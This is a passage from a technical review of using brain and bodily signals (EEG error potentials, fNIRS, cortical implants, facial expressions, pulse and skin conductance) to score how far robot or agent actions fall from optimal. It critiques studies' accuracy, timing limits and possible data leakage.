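The Pe did not differ significantly between the groups on the first day or the last, although the researchers had expected decoder feedback to produce a larger Pe than ordinary training. At 3° the Pe rose significantly only in the group with decoder feedback, though the difference between the two trends was not significant. At 6° it rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 0.90 to 1.51 microvolts with ordinary feedback and from 0.92 to 1.51 with decoder feedback.

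That increase is a problem for using the response to measure errors. By the fifth day, the same 6° rotation produced a Pe about two-thirds larger than on the first. A decoder not updated since day 1 might well score the error as worse, even though only the viewer had changed. Liu and colleagues retrained their decoder after every run of 32 trials, partly to keep up with changes like this.

### Finding an error without knowing when it happened

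The decoder scores so far come from time-locked analysis, meaning the researchers knew when the error began and cut the recording at that point. This is easy with a cursor that jumps once every few seconds. When a robot arm drifts slowly off course, the error has no clear starting point, so a decoder has to search for the response continuously.

Iwane and colleagues tried both methods. Their continuous decoder evaluated a sliding window 32 times a second and raised an alarm when the probability, smoothed over recent windows, passed a threshold. In the second session, the two methods gave these results:

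| Trials | Correctly classified, time-locked | Correctly classified, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 94% | 95% |
| 20° | 62% | 35% |
| 40° | 88% | 60% |
| 60° | 94% | 72% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on trials with a rotation and on trials without one, fell from 89 to 76 percent, and from 89 to 81 percent in the third session. It fell most for small errors, probably because they evoke weaker and later responses. When the continuous decoder detected an error, it did so about 0.85 seconds after the rotation began. It could hardly have been faster, because the researchers had trained it on recordings that ran until 0.8 seconds after the rotation.

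The continuous score also had a narrower range. Its average rose from 0.63 without a rotation to 0.93 at 60°, while the time-locked score rose from 0.21 to 0.86. The range may be narrower because a typical 3.5-second trial contains over 100 overlapping windows, and some of them will resemble an error by chance. If an agent were rewarded with 1 − p, its average reward would differ by only 0.30 between no rotation and a 60° rotation, compared with 0.65 for the time-locked score.

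### Experiments that found no effect of size

Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, found no effect of error severity. Ten people steered a cursor around falling blocks in a video game, and every few seconds the software turned the cursor's direction by 45°, 90° or 180° for two seconds. A decoder could distinguish these deflections from normal play with about 65 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained it to distinguish one angle from another, its accuracy was 47.1 to 50.5 percent, no better than guessing.

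Spüler and Niethammer suggested that all three deflections may have felt equally severe, and recommended trying smaller angles such as 15° and 30°. Later results from Iwane and colleagues support this explanation, since their curve was already flat above 30° and the smallest deflection in the game was 45°. The decoder's weak performance could also be a cause, because a signal that barely separates errors from normal play is unlikely to separate errors of different sizes. Spüler and Niethammer had about 600 deflections per person, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation.

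The same experiment revealed another difficulty with using a single scale of badness. Sometimes the player hit a block, which ended the game a second later. The response to a collision had a different shape from the response to a deflection, and it began almost at the moment of impact, presumably because players saw the collision coming. A decoder could tell the two kinds of error apart about 75 percent of the time. If different kinds of error produce different waveforms, a decoder trained to grade one kind may give meaningless scores to another.

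The size of an error may also matter less to someone who is only watching. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023), in *Slip or fallacy?*, recorded 21 pianists as they played difficult pieces on a muted keyboard, and compared notes that were one white key off with notes two keys off. The error-related negativity (ERN), the early dip in the error-related potential, averaged −1.07 microvolts for correct notes, −1.87 for small errors and −3.16 for large ones. All of these differences were significant.

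Another 23 pianists then learned one of the pieces by heart and watched silent videos of it being played. Their equivalent response averaged −0.44 microvolts for correct notes, −1.19 for small errors and −1.35 for large ones. The response to errors differed from the response to correct notes, but did not differ significantly between small and large errors.

This is a warning for any method that records people watching a robot, but the observers had the hard task of seeing, without sound, whether a finger had landed one or two keys away from the right one. They undercounted the errors in 77 percent of the videos, and missed errors dilute the average response to both small and large errors. Albrecht and Bellebaum also note that small and large errors were about equally rare in the videos, so the observers may have been reacting to how unexpected an error was rather than to its size.

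Other experiments did find graded responses in people who only watched. Zander's participants, for example, had no control over the cursor during calibration. In a control experiment by Iwane and colleagues, 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse and later watched a replay of their own movements. In both conditions, the response grew with the size of the rotation (20°, 40° or 60°), and participants had to report any disturbance they saw. Viewers seem able to show a graded response when errors are easy to see and they are looking for them. Someone who glances at a robot now and then may respond more like the pianists who watched silent videos.

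### The shape of the response curve

Most of these results fit a curve with a threshold at the bottom, a roughly linear middle and a ceiling at the top. Iwane and colleagues described theirs with the formula

y = k₁ + k₂ / (1 + e^(−k₃(x − k₄)))

where x is the rotation in degrees, k₁ the lowest value, k₂ the height of the rise, k₃ its steepness and k₄ its midpoint.

Because of this shape, the score gives a good estimate of mid-sized errors but a poor one of small and large errors. The invented values k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.65, k₃ = 0.2 and k₄ = 12 give a curve similar to the measured one, and this example assumes that noise can move the score up or down by 0.05. A 12° error has a true score of 0.525, and scores from 0.475 to 0.575 correspond to angles between about 10° and 14°, so the estimate is good. A 30° error has a true score of 0.83. If noise lowers it to 0.78, it looks like a 23° error,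 and if noise raises it to 0.88, it is above the curve's ceiling and matches no angle. A 3° error scores 0.29 and a perfect movement scores 0.25, a difference smaller than the noise.

The ceiling was near 30° for people steering a cursor with a joystick and above 120° for people watching one jump around a grid. The decoder may cause part of the ceiling, because the logistic function flattens large values. In Iwane and colleagues' experiment, the response became larger and faster from 20° to 40° to 60°, even though the probability had nearly stopped rising. Using w·x + b directly might preserve some of that information, but it would not remove the ceiling entirely, because the voltage peak in Zander and colleagues' experiment leveled off before any decoder was applied.

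The harm an error does can follow a very different curve from the neural score. A cursor that is off course by an angle θ wastes about 1 − cos θ of its movement, which is only 0.02 at 12° and 0.13 at 30°, but 0.50 at 60°. The neural score rises mostly before 30°, where little movement is wasted. Between 30° and 60°, the wasted share nearly quadruples while the score hardly changes.

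## Regression from blood-oxygen signals in the prefrontal cortex

Unlike the two-class EEG decoders, some decoders in the Tufts fNIRS study learned to predict a numerical label for each stretch of recording. The study is the most direct attempt so far to estimate from brain data how far an action was from optimal. Santaniello and colleagues presented a short first version in June 2025 and followed it in November with a longer paper, which AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, accepted for 2026.

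### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 through fliers at a university and online. There were six tasks: watching or controlling the agent in each of three domains (the robot arm, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird). Each person did three or four of these, chosen at random, in a session of at most an hour. A task lasted 2 to 5 minutes, so each person contributed between 6 and 20 minutes of recording. If the tasks were spread evenly, each had between about 12 and 17 participants.

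In the passive tasks, the agent started out competently. The software then made it fail with a probability of about 0.3, by having it take unlikely actions in the games and by adding noise or giving it a wrong goal in the robot task. Participants were told to watch and reflect on how well the agent was doing.

In the active tasks, participants moved the arm with an Xbox controller or played the games on a keyboard. They knew the goal but had to learn the controls as they went. The label describes the participant's own actions, so the decoder uses brain activity recorded during the task to estimate how well the participant is performing. This differs from inferring a viewer's opinion of a robot, even though the labels and the model are the same.

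### From infrared light to 48 numbers

The headband was part of an ISS OxiplexTS, a device with pulsating infrared lasers. It measures the intensity of the returning light and its phase, which is how far the pulses have shifted when they return. The researchers used both measurements from the left and right sides of the prefrontal cortex, giving eight channels in total. Participants sat still for 20 seconds before each task as a baseline. The researchers then used a fourth-order Butterworth filter to reduce the parts of the signal that changed at unwanted speeds. Such filters can remove a heartbeat, for example, which is much faster than the blood response.

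The researchers cut the filtered signal into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, starting a new window every 1 to 2 seconds. Two neighboring 6-second windows that start a second apart share 5 seconds of data. For each channel in each window, the researchers calculated six statistics:

- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the slope of the best-fitting straight line
- the intercept, which is where that line starts
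- the skewness, which measures whether the readings are lopsided around their mean
- the kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme readings

Suppose one channel gives the readings 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7 at one-second intervals. The mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 2.3, the slope is 1.5 per second and the intercept is 0. The skewness is positive because the 7 lies far above the rest. Six statistics for each of eight channels give 48 features, which are the decoder's only input.

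Each window gets one label, taken from its final moment. The continuous label is the action distance at that moment. To assign the class labels, the researchers first found the point of failure, the moment when an attempt started to go wrong. In the two-class version, every window after that point counts as suboptimal. The three-class version also uses the size of the error to separate suboptimal behavior from worst-case behavior.

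In the first version of the study, the F1 score of one neural network rose from 72 to 86.3 percent when Santaniello and colleagues kept only the mean, skewness and standard deviation. If they chose this subset because it did best on the test data, the higher score would overstate the network's performance. The later paper uses all six statistics.

### How well the classifiers did

F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of windows the decoder calls suboptimal that really are, and recall is the share of suboptimal windows that it finds:

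F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 100 suboptimal windows and the decoder flags 100 windows, 67 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. On balanced data, a decoder that labeled every window suboptimal would also get an F1 of 0.67 for that class, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. It would get 0 for the other class, so its average over the classes would be low. The researchers seem to have averaged this way, because in the first version the scores for optimal, suboptimal and worst-case behavior were 76, 67 and 72 percent, and their mean is close to the overall score of 72.2.

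The AAAI paper reports a mean F1 of 0.67 for two classes and 0.46 for three, compared with 0.50 and 0.33 for random guessing. The researchers trained the models for these scores on a group of people and tested them on other windows from the same people. The table gives the results for a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. "Known" refers to participants in the training data, "new" to a held-out participant, and "tuned" to a held-out participant after further training on 20 percent of that person's data.

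| Task | Two classes: known | New | Tuned | Three classes: known | New | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, passive | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, active | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, passive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lunar Lander, active | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Flappy Bird, passive | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
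| Flappy Bird, active | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

For known participants, the two-class decoder beat chance in every task, but its individual judgments were not reliable. With a score of 0.72, it would misjudge more than a quarter of windows. The three-class decoder performed at chance for people watching Flappy Bird and often confused neighboring classes elsewhere.

Models trained and tested on one person did better, with an F1 of 0.79 for two classes and 0.75 for three. None of them could predict the agent's performance from another person's recordings.

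### What the high regression scores mean

The regressors look much more successful. With known participants, their mean R² was 0.77 for passive tasks and 0.81 for active tasks. An R² of 0.77 means that the typical prediction error was about half that of always guessing the mean, because the error scales with the square root of 1 − R². Santaniello and colleagues conclude that the blood signal contains finer information than a few categories can capture.

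However, a decoder can reach a high R² without tracking differences between individual actions. Suppose the arm spends half its time working, with an average action distance of 0.1, and half failing, with an average of 0.9. Within each phase, the distance varies from action to action with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total variance is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. A decoder that identifies the phase perfectly, but detects no differences between actions within it, will always predict 0.1 or 0.9. It explains 0.16 of the 0.20, for an R² of 0.80. The Tufts regressors could therefore have reached their scores without distinguishing small mistakes from large ones.

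The classifiers' poor results are also hard to reconcile with the regressors' good ones. In the same example, suppose the decoder identifies the phase correctly 72 percent of the time, roughly the two-class result for people watching the robot. Its best predictions are then 0.68 when it classifies the arm as failing and 0.32 when it classifies the arm as working. These give an R² of only about 0.15, far below 0.77.

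The classifiers and regressors had different data and labels, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers discarded windows to balance the classes, so the classifiers had less data. The class labels mark everything after the point of failure as suboptimal, while the continuous label can change with every action. The type of model also matters. In the first version, random forests and k-nearest neighbors (which predicts by averaging the labels of the most similar training windows) generally gave the best regressions. The overlap between neighboring windows may also have inflated the scores.

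### What happened with new participants

The regressors failed with held-out participants. Even in the best case, the active Lunar Lander task, R² was 0.01. After further training on 30 percent of the held-out participant's data, R² rose to 0.23, which means the typical error was about 12 percent smaller than from guessing the mean. In the other five tasks, this extra training did not make the regressors good enough to use.

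The two-class decoders averaged 0.49 with new participants, which is chance. Santaniello and colleagues see some promise in the score of 0.54 for people watching the robot, but that is a small margin over chance for a system meant to work with new people. They report in the abstract that fine-tuning raised the scores by 17 percent for two classes and 41 percent for three, which are relative gains. Averaged over the six tasks in the table, the two-class score rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a relative gain of about 13 percent, and the three-class score rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

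The tuning used very little data. Twenty percent of a 2- to 5-minute task is 24 to 60 seconds, which yields 12 to 60 windows, and fewer after balancing. It is encouraging that so little data helped at all, but the tuned two-class models still did worse in every task than the models tested on known participants.

Physical variation may partly explain the failure. People's skulls differ in thickness, the headband sits slightly differently on each forehead, and the same event can produce a larger or slower blood response in one person than in another. Santaniello and colleagues list such variation among the limits of fNIRS.

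A less favorable explanation is that the decoders learned to recognize the participants. Suppose one person plays Lunar Lander badly and has an unusually high average reading in one channel, while a skilled player has a low one. A decoder trained on both can predict a large error whenever it sees the high reading and often be right, without having learned how brains respond to mistakes. That association would not help it with a new person. Recognizing participants would help most in the active tasks, where skill varies between people, whereas in the passive tasks the software made the agent fail at about the same rate for everyone.

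### Why a slow response is hard to tie to one action

Each window's label describes the action at its very end, but the blood response takes about 5 seconds to peak, so the window ends before the blood has reacted to that action.

Suppose the arm starts to fail 10 seconds into a recording, the attempt ends at 14 seconds, and the next attempt goes well. A 6-second window that ends at 12 seconds is labeled "suboptimal", but the blood flow in it mostly reflects what the participant saw before the failure. A window that ends at 19 seconds is labeled "optimal", but it contains most of the response to the failure. Training on these windows would lead the decoder to associate each label with the wrong response.

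The problem is smaller if failures last a long time, because the action at the end of the window then resembles the actions a few seconds earlier. According to Santaniello and colleagues, though, the point of failure usually came only a few seconds before the reward showed that the attempt was lost, so many responses must have peaked after the attempt was over. A decoder could still use the slope of the signal to detect the start of the rise, but this is a much weaker signal than the peak.

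Researchers could shift the labels, so that a window ending at 17 seconds gets the label for the action at 12. This corrects the average delay but not the blurring. If the arm makes one mistake of size 3, the curve is nearly the same as if it makes three mistakes of size 1 a second apart, because the response to each mistake lasts much longer than a second. No decoder can determine from the curve alone which happened.

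In their 2026 paper on robot training, Santaniello and colleagues used even shorter windows, of 4 seconds. At the typical delay, the response to any event in such a window peaks after the window has ended. They acknowledge that future work should correct for the delay with standard methods.

### What fNIRS offers in exchange

A slow signal is less of a problem when the quantity being measured also changes slowly. Tufts HCI Lab's *The Tufts fNIRS to Mental Workload Dataset* contains recordings from 68 people doing memory tasks of varying difficulty, and its decoders use 30-second windows to estimate how hard a person is working. Workload can stay much the same for that long, and a 5-second delay affects only about a sixth of the window, compared with nearly all of a 6-second window.

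fNIRS may suit judgments about whole attempts better than judgments about single actions. A participant who has watched the arm fumble for half a minute may be in a lasting state of frustration or doubt, and a blood-oxygen signal could reflect that state even without a clear moment of error. EEG decoders struggle in this situation, as Iwane and colleagues found with their continuous decoder. The learning algorithm would still have to work out which actions had made the attempt go badly.

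fNIRS tolerates movement, which is also useful when people steer a robot by hand or work next to one, although Santaniello and colleagues list motion among the remaining sources of noise. In 2026 the group proposed combining fNIRS with EEG. EEG could help pinpoint when a sudden error occurred, while fNIRS tracked how the person felt about the agent over a longer period. The Tufts participants wore only the fNIRS headband, so their data can't show how much adding EEG would help.

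### Workload and boredom

After the tasks, participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about a task's mental, physical and time demands and the person's own effort, frustration and performance. They gave playing Lunar Lander particularly high ratings in every category. They found watching the two games boring and gave it the lowest ratings overall.

Santaniello and colleagues suggest that low engagement may have weakened the signal in the passive tasks. The clearest support comes from Flappy Bird, where the three-class score was 0.35 for people who watched and 0.51 for people who played. But the two-class scores for the same game were almost equal, and in Lunar Lander the three-class score was higher for watching than for playing, despite the large difference in workload. The best two-class result came from people watching the robot. Boredom may well matter, but workload ratings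 alone do not predict how well the decoder will perform on a task.

### Changes between versions, and access to the data

In the first version, from June 2025, the neural network scored an average of 76.7 percent for two classes and 72.2 percent for three across conditions. The means fell to 67 and 46 percent in the AAAI paper, with the same number of participants. The first version lists imbalanced data as a limitation, and the AAAI paper balances the classes, which may explain part of the drop. A decoder can score well on imbalanced data by learning how common each class is, with little help from the signal.

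The definition of the continuous label also changed. The first version gives KL divergence as the error for all three domains, but this formula applies to probabilities, and the coordinates of an arm movement are not probabilities and can be negative. The later paper uses straight-line distance for the robot instead.

It is also unclear how often the robot failed. The first version gives the probability of a switch to failure as about 0.3, whereas Santaniello and colleagues (2026) describe the data from watching the robot as roughly half optimal and half suboptimal. Both could be true if, for instance, failed attempts ran much longer than successful ones.

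The researchers revised the preprint of the AAAI paper three times in January and February 2026. The abstract published in the proceedings that March reports the same 25 participants, three domains and average scores as the preprint.

The group describes the dataset as public, but it may be hard to find. The code and data links in the 2026 robot paper contain the placeholder "your-profile" in place of an account name. In April 2026, Tufts HCI Lab's *Code and Datasets* offered two datasets on mental workload, from 68 and 53 people, and did not appear to include the robot and game recordings. With the recordings and code, other researchers could shift the labels by 5 seconds, or check whether the regressors can still predict the error within a failing phase.

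## Implanted electrodes and bodily signals

An electrode inside the skull records the brain's electrical activity directly, so it avoids the five-second delay of fNIRS and the blurring that the skull causes in EEG. Cameras and skin sensors require no surgery, but they record the body's reaction instead of brain activity. Researchers have used all of these to evaluate actions but have rarely compared the results with a standard of optimality.

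### Slowing a cursor when it goes wrong

In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) worked with four men who had spinal cord injuries and electrode arrays in their motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Each participant moved a cursor by imagining a movement. One decoder converted motor cortex activity to a cursor velocity, and a second used it to estimate the probability that the cursor was moving away from its target.

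To train the second decoder, the researchers labeled each 80-millisecond stretch as an error if the distance to the target was growing and as correct if it was shrinking. They also labeled the last 200 milliseconds before each error as an error. This helped the decoder react sooner without significantly changing its accuracy.

The standard is lenient. As Gontier and colleagues point out, a cursor that spirals slowly toward the target counts as correct the whole way. So does a cursor that moves at 80° to the direct line to a distant target, although it wastes about 83 percent of its movement.

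The decoder's output also worked poorly as a graded score, because the probability was nearly always close to 0 or 1. The type of decoder may be partly responsible, since a naive Bayes classifier treats its inputs as independent evidence. If ten electrodes repeat the same evidence, and each gives odds of 3 to 1 for an error, the classifier multiplies them into odds of about 59,000 to 1. Gontier and colleagues leave predicting the size and direction of an error to future work.

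Three of the four participants then used the system live. Whenever the probability of an error passed 0.85, the system cut the cursor's speed to 30 percent of the decoded value. Researchers in an earlier experiment with monkeys had stopped the movement completely, but Gontier and colleagues only slowed it so that participants could still see what was going wrong and correct it. They compared six measures with and without the slowing: success rate, targets reached per second, path length, angular error, deviation from the straight path, and perceived difficulty.

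| Participant | Typical success rate without damping | Measures that improved significantly |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 37% | Success rate, targets per second, difficulty |
| P2 | 93% | All six |
| P4 | 99% | Deviation from the straight path, difficulty |

Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 comparisons, and there were 11, so damping very probably had some effect. It is less certain that the effect came from detecting errors. Damping also slows the cursor, which makes it easier to control, and this could explain the results. Gontier and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because the drop in average speed was often not significant. They could test it directly by slowing the cursor equally often at random moments.

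The benefit carried over to some other tasks without new training data. P2 did better at dragging objects across the screen, and P4 was faster at a video game task in which he had to hold a cup still under an ice dispenser.

### A judgment or a faulty command

It is unclear whether the second decoder detects the participant's judgment of the movement or the cause of the error. Motor cortex produces the command that moves the cursor. The researchers were less able to infer where the participant wanted to move the cursor from brain activity during errors and in the 200 milliseconds before them. The decoder may therefore be detecting a poor command.

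Gontier and colleagues lean toward the view that participants anticipated the error. Their evidence is that activity just before an error resembled activity during it, with no significant difference in three of the four participants. But a poor command that begins before the cursor goes off course and continues afterward would produce the same resemblance.

This matters for judging robots because someone who only watches a robot arm sends it no commands, so a decoder that detects poor commands would have nothing to detect. The experiment can't settle the question because every participant was controlling the cursor.

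### Recordings from the surface of the brain

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain. Its spatial detail falls between that of EEG and that of electrodes inside the cortex, according to *An Electrocorticographic Brain Interface in an Individual with Tetraplegia*.

In *Detection of Error Related Neuronal Responses Recorded by Electrocorticography in Humans* (2013), Milekovic, Ball and colleagues recorded brain activity in four people with epilepsy as they steered a spaceship around falling blocks with a joystick. Sometimes the ship hit a block, and sometimes the software made it move the wrong way for half a second. A decoder searched the recording continuously for both kinds of error. It detected 87 percent of the collisions and 64 percent of the wrong-way movements to within about 0.4 seconds, but 24 percent of its collision detections and 61 percent of its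 wrong-way detections were false.

The best places to detect collisions often differed from the best places to detect reversals. This fits Spüler and Niethammer's finding that collisions and deflections produced different EEG responses. Wilson, Sarma and colleagues later mapped error-specific high-frequency activity in three people who controlled a cursor along one dimension (*Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control*, 2019).

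These decoders looked for distinct events, whereas Rouanne, Costecalde and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised adaptation of an ECoG based brain–computer interface*, evaluated movement moment by moment in one person with tetraplegia. The participant steered a cursor with imagined movements, and the researchers measured the angle between each movement and the direct line to the target. They labeled moments with angles under 60° as correct and those with angles over 90° as errors, and discarded the rest. Given one erroneous and one correct moment, the decoder gave the erroneous one the higher error score about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a second task, with four separate hand and wrist movements, the figure was 57 percent.

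Even this weak signal was useful for training. From stored recordings, Rouanne and colleagues kept only the moments when the error decoder was most certain, at which it was right about 71 percent of the time. They used these moments to train a new cursor decoder from scratch, then measured how well its output matched the ideal direction, with 1 being a perfect match. It scored 0.12, compared with 0.20 for a decoder trained on the true directions and almost zero for one trained on shuffled error scores. *NEuroMOrphic Neural-Response Decoding System for Adaptive and Personalized Neuro-Prosthetics’ Control* is also about automatic recalibration, again with only two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

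### What an implant offers, and to whom

An implant's main advantages are speed and access to fast brain activity that is hard to record through the skull. Milekovic and colleagues detected errors better by combining slow and fast brain activity than by using either alone. Gontier and colleagues could slow a cursor while an error was still happening, which no fNIRS system could do. But none of these studies predicted the size of an error, and better hardware alone did not make detection reliable.

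Few people have such electrodes. The participants were patients with paralysis in clinical trials, or people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to plan surgery. The grid in the spaceship study covered about 64 square centimeters, and implanting one requires a similarly large opening in the skull. A patch of just four electrodes kept 82 percent of the information about collisions and 74 percent of the information about reversals, but these figures are for the best patch, which the researchers picked afterward.

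Implants also need upkeep. Gontier and colleagues recalibrated both of their decoders every day, which took 120 trials. P2's arrays still worked nearly ten years after surgery, though with weaker signals. Error detection is a useful addition for someone who already controls a device through an implant, but evaluating a robot is not a good enough reason to have brain surgery.

### Facial reactions and the gap

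In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a camera instead. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi earn 6 points for picking up a passenger and lose 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The taxi's earnings determined their pay. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi. A neural network learned to predict from their head and face movements which of the three events had just happened.

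The network ranked the three events by value significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same people. In informal live trials with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimates of the rewards, and in nine of the trials it earned more than a random policy would. The researchers also adapted the network to rank a robot arm's eight attempts at sorting recycling. Its ranking, averaged over viewers, had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking.

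But the network predicted rewards rather than how good each decision was. Cui and colleagues also tried to predict Q\*, whether each action was optimal, and the advantage Q\* − V\*, which is the negative of the suboptimality gap. On new data, none of these models ever did better than predicting the mean.

They suspect that timing was the problem. If the taxi turns away from a passenger, the gap can jump from one step to the next while the viewer's face hardly changes. The network then receives two nearly identical recordings with different labels. Pickups are easier to learn from because uneventful steps usually separate them. Viewers may also react more to events than to choices, since a wrong turn wastes time but causes nothing dramatic on the screen.

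Individual expressions were hard to interpret too. Smiles were common but not strongly associated with good or bad events, and single gestures were of little use for telling a loss of 1 point from a loss of 5.

### A car rewarded for calm

Fear and effort increase the body's arousal. The heart beats faster, the skin sweats, and blood moves away from the fingers, which weakens the pulse there. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used this change in finger pulse to train a simulated car.

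Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. A neural network learned to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from what the driver could see. The car then learned to drive with no person present, using this reward:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, such as speed, r̃ is the predicted pulse, and λ sets the balance between them. A strong predicted pulse means a calm driver, so the car gets more reward where the driver would have been calm.

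Suppose driving on earns r = 1 and r̃ = 0.6, while standing still in an open space earns r = 0 and r̃ = 0.9. With λ = 0.25, driving scores 0.70 and standing still scores 0.675, so the car drives. With λ = 0.1, driving scores 0.64 and standing still scores 0.81, so the car stands still. Similarly, McDuff and Kapoor found that with too little weight on the task, the car stayed safe but hardly moved. With a more balanced weighting, such as λ = 0.25, it learned faster than with either reward alone, and it also beat a car rewarded for keeping its distance from walls.

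It is less clear how well the network predicted the pulse. On the last quarter of each recording, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, far lower than that of random predictions, but random predictions are easy to beat. The main driving experiments used the network with the largest error, 0.189. If the random predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing that driver's mean pulse would have done better, with an error of at most 0.18. The network may have helped the car mainly by learning which views looked dangerous, without tracking the driver's pulse closely.

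*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) uses a similar design with a predicted EEG response in place of the pulse.

### Skin conductance and heart rate

A more recent paper, *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), predicted how safe passengers felt. Thirty-two people rode in a moving simulator and turned a knob between 0 and 10 to show how comfortable they were. A neural network predicted the knob's position from five seconds of data. Its predictions were judged against the passengers' own ratings rather than the quality of the driving.

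| Input | Average error on test data |
|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 1.66 points |
| The car's accelerations | 1.33 points |
| Both | 1.35 points |

Adding skin conductance to predictions based on the car's movements did not reduce the average error. This comparison favors the movements because the car repeated the same maneuvers in every run, so the test data closely resembled the training data. With skin conductance alone, predictions for all 14 held-out participants correlated positively with their ratings, 11 of them significantly. That looks better than the fNIRS regressors' results with new people, but everyone experienced the same drives, so a shared pattern over time could explain much of the correlation.

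Facial expressions were a less useful signal. Of the 24 people whose expressions the researchers could analyze, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the most critical event. Eight of the other nine looked happy, perhaps out of relief.

The discomfort ratings depended on more than the car's actions. In the more aggressive driving style, they doubled when a pedestrian was crossing, even though the car braked in the same way and always stopped in time. Passengers seem to have reacted to the possibility that the car would hit the pedestrian.

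Heart rate can move in the opposite direction from risk. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, a 2025 study of automated driving, passengers in the high-risk condition had a faster heart rate at first, but it gradually fell as the car drove without errors, while heart rate in the low-risk condition stayed high. The researchers suggest that the high-risk group learned to trust the car, while the low-risk group met more difficult traffic than it had expected.

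### Bad actions that alarm nobody

Arousal rises with threat and effort, so it can predict suboptimality only when bad actions are also alarming or demanding. Suppose a driverless car loses 1 point per minute of travel and 1,000 points for a serious crash. The direct route takes 10 minutes, and a quiet country road takes 25.

| Action | Suboptimality gap | Likely arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Take the direct route | 0 | Low |
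| Take the quiet country road | 15 | Low |
| Brake hard for a child who runs into the road | 0 | High |
| Overtake on a blind bend with a 10% chance of a crash | About 100 | High |

The country road wastes 15 minutes but doesn't frighten anyone. The emergency stop is the best possible action, but a decoder that uses arousal would rate it as worse than the detour because it frightens everyone. More training data would not help, because the body's reactions to the two calm actions are similar, as are its reactions to the two alarming ones.

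Problems that develop slowly are hard to detect from bodily signals, even when people dislike them. Van Elburg and colleagues describe earlier driving research in which pupil size, blinking and heart rate variability revealed sudden uncomfortable events, such as a close approach to another vehicle, but not discomfort that developed slowly. Effort can also cause false alarms. Someone who steers a robot arm perfectly through a narrow opening may have wide pupils and a fast heartbeat even though every action is optimal.

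Surprise and workload confound brain signals, but a person can produce an error response without feeling fear. A passenger who knows the area may notice the wrong turn onto the country road and produce an error-related potential while staying calm. If the passenger doesn't know that a shorter route exists, there will probably be no reaction in the brain or the body.

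## Testing whether a decoder predicts new data

The Tufts regressors reached high R² values, 0.77 for watched tasks and 0.81 for controlled ones, when tested on people whose recordings were also in the training data. To interpret such a score, readers need to know how the researchers separated training data from test data.

### Overlapping windows

When 6-second windows start one second apart, each shares 83 percent of its data with the next. If researchers randomly assign 60 percent of the windows to training, the chance that neither neighbor of a test window is in the training set is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. About 84 percent of test windows therefore have an immediate neighbor in the training set, and 97 percent have a training window that starts within 2 seconds of them.

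A model can then score well by matching each test window to training windows from nearly the same moment. Suppose a test window covers seconds 61 to 67 of one person's recording. The training set contains the window from 60 to 66, with a label of 0.8, and the window from 62 to 68, with a label of 0.9. These are the two training windows most similar to the test window, so a model that averages their labels predicts 0.85. This is probably close to the true label, because the arm was doing much the same thing a second earlier and a second later. The method would work just as well if the headband had recorded only a slow rise in forehead temperature.

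If labels one second apart have a correlation of 0.9, copying the neighboring label gives an R² of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The Tufts regressors scored about the same, although Santaniello and colleagues don't report how strongly their labels were correlated.

This problem is a form of data leakage, which means that information about the test data reaches the model during training.

### What could explain the Tufts scores

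Santaniello and colleagues split their data 60-20-20 into training, test and validation sets. They don't say whether they kept windows from the same attempt in the same set, and the first version of the study doesn't describe a split. The code would show this, but the link to it in the AAAI paper contains the same unfilled placeholder as the link in the 2026 robot paper.

If the split was random, the filter would have made it easy for the decoder to recognize which moment of a task a window came from. The filter kept fluctuations between 0.001 and 0.2 cycles per second. The slowest of these take 1,000 seconds per cycle, over three times as long as the longest task, so the signal could drift from the start of a task to the end and give each part its own level. The filter also removed most of what changes in under 5 seconds, which makes neighboring windows look even more alike. The researchers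 chose the window length for each task by trying several, which would have raised the scores a little further if they compared the lengths on test data.

The classifiers' modest results are some evidence against leakage. If it was easy to recognize the moment a window came from, the two-class decoders should have benefited too, but their F1 never exceeded 0.72. Santaniello and colleagues removed some neighboring windows when they balanced the classes, but probably few in the data from watching the robot, which was already roughly balanced according to their 2026 paper.

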